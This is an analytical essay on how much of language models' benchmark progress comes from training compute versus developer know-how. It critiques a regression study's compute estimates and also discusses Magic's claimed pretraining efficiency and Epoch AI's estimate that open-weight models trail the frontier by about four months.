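The main measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Mertens and colleagues corrected each score for random guessing and converted the result, y, to log-odds, which can keep rising even though y can't exceed 100 percent. They then fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

C is the training compute, estimated as 6ND. The period effect compares models from three successive periods, after allowing for compute and developer. The group interprets it as shared progress, meaning better methods available to the whole field. The developer effect measures how far one company's models are above or below others with the same compute and period. The model effect is the difference that remains after accounting for these factors.

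The fitted β was 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or 2.2. That would raise a score of 20 percent to about 36, or a score of 50 percent to about 69.

Dividing any other effect by β converts it into compute. For models from July 2024 onward, the period effect was 0.692 relative to the earliest models, which gives

10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

An early developer would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. This is the kind of compute multiplier that Amodei described. The effect for the middle period was almost the same, a factor of 7.8, so the estimates show no shared progress after mid-2024, though they are too imprecise to rule it out.

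Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, developer effects 14 percent, shared progress about 7 percent, and differences between individual models the remaining 47 percent. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45 percent.

The sample is less varied than its size suggests. Most of the data comes from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where 211 base models account for 770 entries. Many entries are therefore fine-tuned versions of a pretrained model they share with other entries, and the group assigned each of them its base model's token count.

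### Compute at the frontier

The best model in the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2 percent. The best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's compute at 10^27.6 operations, about 5,000 times Llama 2's, and divided the improvement as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
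| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole increase. The group also attributed 77 percent of Llama 2's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. It based its summary, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, on these figures. It concluded that no company or country is likely to keep a lead there without better access to compute.

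The percentages depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce 77 and 88 percent if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ operations, where the predicted score is close to zero. Starting from 10²¹ operations would give 62 and 84 percent.

A larger problem is that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. The study uses an estimate from Alan Thompson's website, LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixtieth of the study's figure. Epoch's estimate can't show which figure is right, because Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores, which partly assumes the relationship the study set out to measure.

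Hardware provides a more independent check. Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. If each processor performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Even the largest cluster, running for the longest time with each processor at its full 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach only a third of the study's figure.

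The next table recalculates compute's contribution using the study's own coefficients. Those coefficients would also change somewhat if the group corrected its data.

| Source of the estimate | GPT-4.5's compute | Compute's share of the improvement | Compute's share of GPT-4.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect.ai | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 115% | 88% |
| Hardware, high | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 89% | 80% |
| Hardware, low | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 68% | 74% |
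| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 59% | 72% |

Compute is still the largest contributor in every row. But with the lower compute estimates, its share of GPT-4.5's score is about the same as the 77 percent for Llama 2, so there is little evidence that frontier models have come to depend more on compute. An inflated estimate would also explain the large negative effect for the individual model, which Mertens and colleagues took to mean that GPT-4.5 used compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards.

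The group acknowledged that its figures for closed models were estimates, but considered the trade-off worthwhile because it could then include the leading models. It also repeated the comparison without the closed models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 percent, and compute contributed +1.5 in log-odds. The two scores imply a total increase of about 1.8, but the paper gives 2.5.

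This check also has a problem with how it counts parameters. The group put DeepSeek-V3's compute at 10^25.8 operations, which is what 6ND gives if N includes all 671 billion of the model's parameters. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Epoch AI gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighteenth as much. With that figure, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods or data. The choice of how to count parameters, which had already misled Kaplan's group and Yandex, therefore affects this study's central conclusion as well.

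### Developer differences of up to 61-fold

The developer effects compare each major company with a group of small developers. The factors below express the published coefficients as multiples of compute. A factor of 5 means that the company's models scored as well as small developers' models trained with five times the compute.

| Developer | Compute factor | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
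| Nvidia | 61 | 1.41 (0.07) |
| Microsoft | 61 | 1.41 (0.09) |
| 01.AI | 23 | 1.07 (0.16) |
| xAI | 13 | 0.89 (0.75) |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.81 (0.69) |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.74 (0.66) |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 0.67 (0.20) |
| Google | 6 | 0.63 (0.20) |
| Meta | 5 | 0.54 (0.28) |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.28 (0.22) |

The largest difference between two companies in the table is 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's low position is probably due in part to how the group counted the parameters in DeepSeek's models.

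The estimates are least certain for the companies with the most closely guarded methods. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically significant. Even with β held fixed, OpenAI's 95 percent range runs from about 0.2 to 550 times the small developers' efficiency. The study therefore can't establish whether OpenAI's private methods give it a large advantage or none.

Nvidia's estimate looks precise, but it varies greatly with the size of the models analyzed. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed only the major developers' larger models, Nvidia came last. The coefficients imply that every other company was more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. That is not believable, and a few unusual models probably explain it. A company's effect in this regression is evidently not a fixed measure of its skill.

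### Small models and their teachers

Private methods mattered more for small models. The researchers looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent. In early 2023 it was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 operations. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with 10^21.4 operations, a 50-fold reduction in training compute. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

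However, the figure for Minitron leaves out much of the compute that went into it. Nvidia made the model by cutting down one with 15 billion parameters and training what remained to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 operations cover only that training, on about 100 billion tokens. Microsoft's Phi models, which are also small and efficient, learned partly from text written by larger models. Both companies at the top of the table therefore relied on earlier, larger models whose compute the study did not count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same question about how to count compute for synthetic data, but does not answer it.

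Mertens and colleagues included teacher models in their definition of "secret sauce," along with good datasets, fine-tuning and engineering. That is reasonable for measuring a company's overall advantage, but it means we can't tell from the 61-fold difference what any one ingredient is worth, including the scaling-law coefficients that companies keep to themselves. Some of the ingredients also aren't secret. For example, Nvidia published its method for making Minitron, and a rival with a suitable large model could follow it.

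### A 41-fold spread inside companies

Models from the same developer also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. After adjusting for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Teams in one company can presumably use the same internal scaling laws, so access to those laws is unlikely to explain these differences.

The group suggests specialization, fine-tuning and experimentation as causes of the spread. On MATH Level 5, a test of hard mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold, as one would expect if only some models had special training in mathematics. Errors in the data probably add to the spread, since overstating a model's compute tenfold makes it look a tenth as efficient. The 41-fold figure is therefore weak evidence about how much know-how varies between teams.

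### Other benchmarks, and models after March 2025

The main results come from a single exam, but the group repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models. Compute's share at the frontier was about 75 percent at the start and 73 percent at the end, and the gain from shared progress was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold in the main results. The results also changed little when the group used different time periods or different curves relating compute to scores. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on the choice of exam or equation, but they use many of the same compute figures.

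The study left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When they were included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Such models have since become standard. Epoch roughly estimates that the training techniques behind them let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI used these techniques to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, very likely with less training compute. Results for models up to March 2025 may therefore understate how much new methods have contributed since.

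### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, claims a pretraining advantage as large as any in the study. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), an article from September 8, the company says its methods are more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download). It says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. These are Magic's own claims about a model it had not yet released.

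The company compared the models by their loss in bits per byte.

| Model | Training compute | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, smaller run | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, larger run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |

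The size of the advantage depends on the type of text. The advantage over DeepSeek's model was 48-fold on code, 127-fold on worked mathematics and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Part of the advantage comes from Magic's choice of training data, which favored programming and AI research, so a developer that wanted a general model would gain less.

Magic's account of how it achieved this is consistent with what other developers have described. Its first attempts to train larger models, in late 2024, failed in many ways. The company then focused on stable training, reliable low-precision arithmetic, correct rules for scaling hyperparameters and, above all, finding bugs. After that, it says, the savings came from tens of changes to the architecture, training algorithm, objective and data, whose effects multiplied together.

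To test a change, Magic trains three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, fits a power law and keeps the change if the fit predicts a benefit at large scale. The company found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help large ones. It reports that its September 2026 methods were 505 times as efficient as those of late 2024. If 30 changes produced that gain, for example, each would have had to multiply efficiency by only about 1.23, close to the 1.2 that Amodei said companies often find.

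However, the last step was an extraordinary 24-fold gain in two months, from July to September 2026. Magic gives the total compute for its own models but not their parameter or token counts, so outsiders can't check the 6ND calculation. The hosting company Fireworks checked the results for the open models but not for Magic's. Some of the test code came from Magic's own codebase, which may favor its model, although the company removed matching documents from its training data.

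Models with equal loss also differed in skill. After brief reinforcement learning, Magic's smaller model solved 31 percent of a set of competition math problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65 percent. The larger model solved 72 percent. Magic thinks the other developers used far more reinforcement learning, which could explain the difference, but the test does not show that the smaller model was as good.

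If the claim is right, know-how can be very valuable to a company with little compute. The claim is consistent with compute being important at the frontier, since Magic compared itself with open models, not the best closed ones. Competitors can't do much with the article because it leaves out the hyperparameter scaling rules it describes as essential and doesn't list the tens of changes.

### The four-month lag of open models

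Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were only about four months behind the best models of any kind. The gap should be much larger if private know-how gave the leading companies a large and lasting advantage. Epoch compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better.

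This test is generous because an open model can count as having caught up while its score is still lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on particular skills: six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly.

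Even a short lag would not prove that training methods had spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a developer with less compute to catch up. It can make its own discoveries, reproduce a rival's methods, or train on the output of a rival's model. All three could produce the same lag, but only reproducing a rival's methods requires the knowledge behind them to spread.

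Training on a rival's output may be the most effective of the three. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, while around 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. Epoch guesses, from patchy evidence, that this can reduce the compute needed several-fold. A developer that trains this way acquires some of the rival model's abilities without learning its size, its learning rate or the scaling law behind it.

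The timing is also evidence against simple copying. If a new training run takes three months, as in Epoch's example, a four-month lag would leave a rival one month to work out a new method after seeing the finished model. Some open developers must therefore have started earlier, using published methods, leaks or their own research, or else improved models they had already trained.

Developers do sometimes reproduce each other's results, however. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. In both cases, the news that something was possible, which spreads faster than the method for doing it, may have encouraged rivals to work it out for themselves.

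The amount of compute developers use for experiments is more direct evidence about recipes than the lag is. According to Epoch, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would need some of these experiments even with a rival's full recipe, because developers have to measure learning rates and similar settings again on their own models. But companies with so little compute would be unlikely to use most of it for experiments if they could get complete recipes from rivals.
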